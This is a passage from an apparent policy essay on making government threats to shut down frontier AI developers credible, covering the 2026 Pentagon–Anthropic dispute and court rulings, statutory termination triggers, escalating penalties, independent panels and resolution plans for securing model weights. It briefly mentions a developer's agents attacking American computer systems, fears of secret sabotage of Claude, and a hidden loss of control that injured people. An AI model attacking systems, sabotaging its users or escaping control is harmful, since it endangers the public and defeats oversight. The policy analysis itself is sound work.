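Those agencies could also turn to other suppliers, whose models were still available. If a court closed a developer with a large market share, its competitors would need enough spare computing power to serve its customers. Much of that power might be in data centers that the closed developer had rented, so the court would have to transfer the leases along with the customers.

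Investors' losses affect both sides of the model. A higher V makes termination more frightening to a developer, but it also makes the government less willing to carry it out, especially if pension funds and ordinary savers own the shares. Suppliers would suffer too, and those that have borrowed money to build data centers for the developer could fail if it stopped paying.

Officials would also worry about helping China. If a court destroyed a leading American developer's models, Chinese developers could catch up or move ahead. This is a serious argument against deleting models and scattering research teams, but a weaker one against replacing the owners and managers, because the staff and models could stay in the country. The argument also depends on the developer's work making the United States safer. If its agents keep attacking American computer systems, leaving it alone would also harm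 national security.

Developers can increase K by winning government contracts and making their products hard to replace. Even if they do this for ordinary commercial reasons, it protects them from termination. A government that wants its threats to be believed should therefore avoid relying on one developer for anything essential.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how one frontier developer responded to threatened exclusion. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

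On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

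Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stood. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic kept its restrictions and sued.

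The government had carried out its threat and still didn't get what it wanted. One reason is that exclusion would have lost Anthropic a group of customers but wouldn't have put it out of business. A judge also blocked many of the measures in March, so the company never felt their full effect. Anthropic also had reasons besides money to keep its restrictions, since it believed that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it had given in, it might also have lost employees and customers who shared that view.

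It was also unclear whether obeying would have protected Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin pointed to a later government filing about the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. She concluded that the company couldn't have avoided the measures just by accepting the terms. Anthropic couldn't have read that filing in February, but it shows why severity isn't enough, since a company has little reason to obey if it expects the same punishment either way.

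The government's later conduct also made its position harder to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin treated this as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests that the government had more to lose by excluding Anthropic once the company had a model its agencies wanted.

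The case is an imperfect test of safety penalties because the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model and Anthropic wasn't breaking a safety law. Anthropic was also willing to give up billions of dollars for a principle, so we can infer little from its response about how a developer that breaks safety rules for profit would respond. The threat may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

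Courts have since disagreed about the measures. In August, Lin struck down the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and a designation under one law, and found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

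The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon didn't need to show a bad motive and could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law covered deliberate subversion rather than a supplier's open restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

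On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably agree to do so. More than nine months after the threat, developers still don't know how far the government may go in excluding one of them.

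### Writing the triggers into law

Legislators could make the threat of termination more believable by specifying which violations can lead to it. Two reasonable choices are continuing to run a model after a court has ordered it offline, and deliberately hiding a loss of control that injured people. Both require intent, so an honest mistake wouldn't put a company at risk of termination. Publishing the list also makes it harder for the government to back down, because everyone can see when it has failed to act.

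One objection is that developers will do everything just short of what triggers termination, and legislators can't foresee every dangerous act, so lesser penalties would have to cover the rest. Another is that prosecutors may avoid proving a violation if termination is automatic, much as they spared HSBC a conviction that could have led to the loss of its charter. A law could instead require a public hearing after a triggering act, and require the regulator to give written reasons if it decides not to end the company. Termination would then be uncertain, but even a modest chance of it is enough to deter a developer with a great deal to lose.

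### Using the milder penalties first

A regulator that never fines or suspends anyone gives companies little reason to think it would close one. The enforcement pyramid therefore depends on its middle levels as well as the top. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its regulator is willing to end companies. Suppose also that a willing regulator would always suspend a model after a serious violation, while an unwilling one would do so 10% of the time. If the regulator then suspends a model after such a violation, the developer should raise its estimate from 1% to about 9%.

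The growth limit on Wells Fargo and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos show that US officials will impose expensive restrictions on large companies. But both companies stayed in business, so a skeptical developer could conclude that officials will go no further than temporary restrictions. The regulator would still need the power to skip the lower steps when a first violation could be catastrophic.

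### Giving the decision to someone independent

An elected official who closes a major developer may lose donations and the next election. Legislators could give the decision to a panel whose members serve fixed terms and have a legal duty to protect public safety. The panel would still consider the harm to customers, but it would have less reason to consider donations or elections, so K would be lower. Similarly, governments let independent central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to abandon a policy when it begins to hurt.

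An independent panel would give a few unelected people power over companies worth trillions of dollars. Court review would limit that power, but it would also slow the decision, and judges in the Anthropic cases reached different conclusions about the same conduct. A president might try to remove the panel's members or appoint obedient ones. The panel would also need technical experts, many of whom would have worked for the developers or would hope to. Independence makes a threat more believable only if the law also protects the panel from politicians and the industry.

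### A resolution plan for an AI developer

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. Regulators can reject a plan, restrict a bank that doesn't fix it, and eventually order it to sell parts of its business. In 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five large banks and later restricted Wells Fargo's expansion until it corrected its plan.

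A frontier developer's plan would list the hospitals, power companies, public agencies and other customers that couldn't safely lose service overnight. It would include backup models for them, with the switch tested in advance. It would also list the staff and data centers needed to keep essential services running under a court-appointed manager. The transition might not need public money. The developer in the earlier example spends only half its revenue on running costs, so its customers could pay for the transition if enough of them stayed.

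The plan would also have to secure the model weights. The developer could keep a list of every copy, limit who can export one, and give an outside custodian the power to freeze access as soon as a court acts. The court could then decide which models to transfer and which to delete. But the custodian would be another target for spies, and the developer would still need constant access to its weights to run its products, so the plan could make theft harder but couldn't rule it out.

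If the plan cut the cost of closing the developer from $200 billion to $40 billion, closing it would cost less than the $60 billion cost of backing down, and the government's threat would become believable. But buyers will pay more for a business that keeps working through a smooth transfer, so shareholders may recover more and have less to fear. A law could reduce this effect by using some of the sale proceeds to compensate victims, though shareholders would probably challenge it in court.

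Banks' experience also shows that officials may not use a plan they have prepared. In 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. That avoided the risk of an untested procedure but left Switzerland with one much larger bank. If a few AI developers absorbed a closed competitor's customers, each would then be harder to close.

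A regulator could avoid this by running the services through a temporary company while it looked for several buyers. US authorities set up a temporary bank after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, and sold most of it about two weeks later. A temporary AI company would be harder to run because it would need the engineers who understand the models, and a competitor could hire them immediately.
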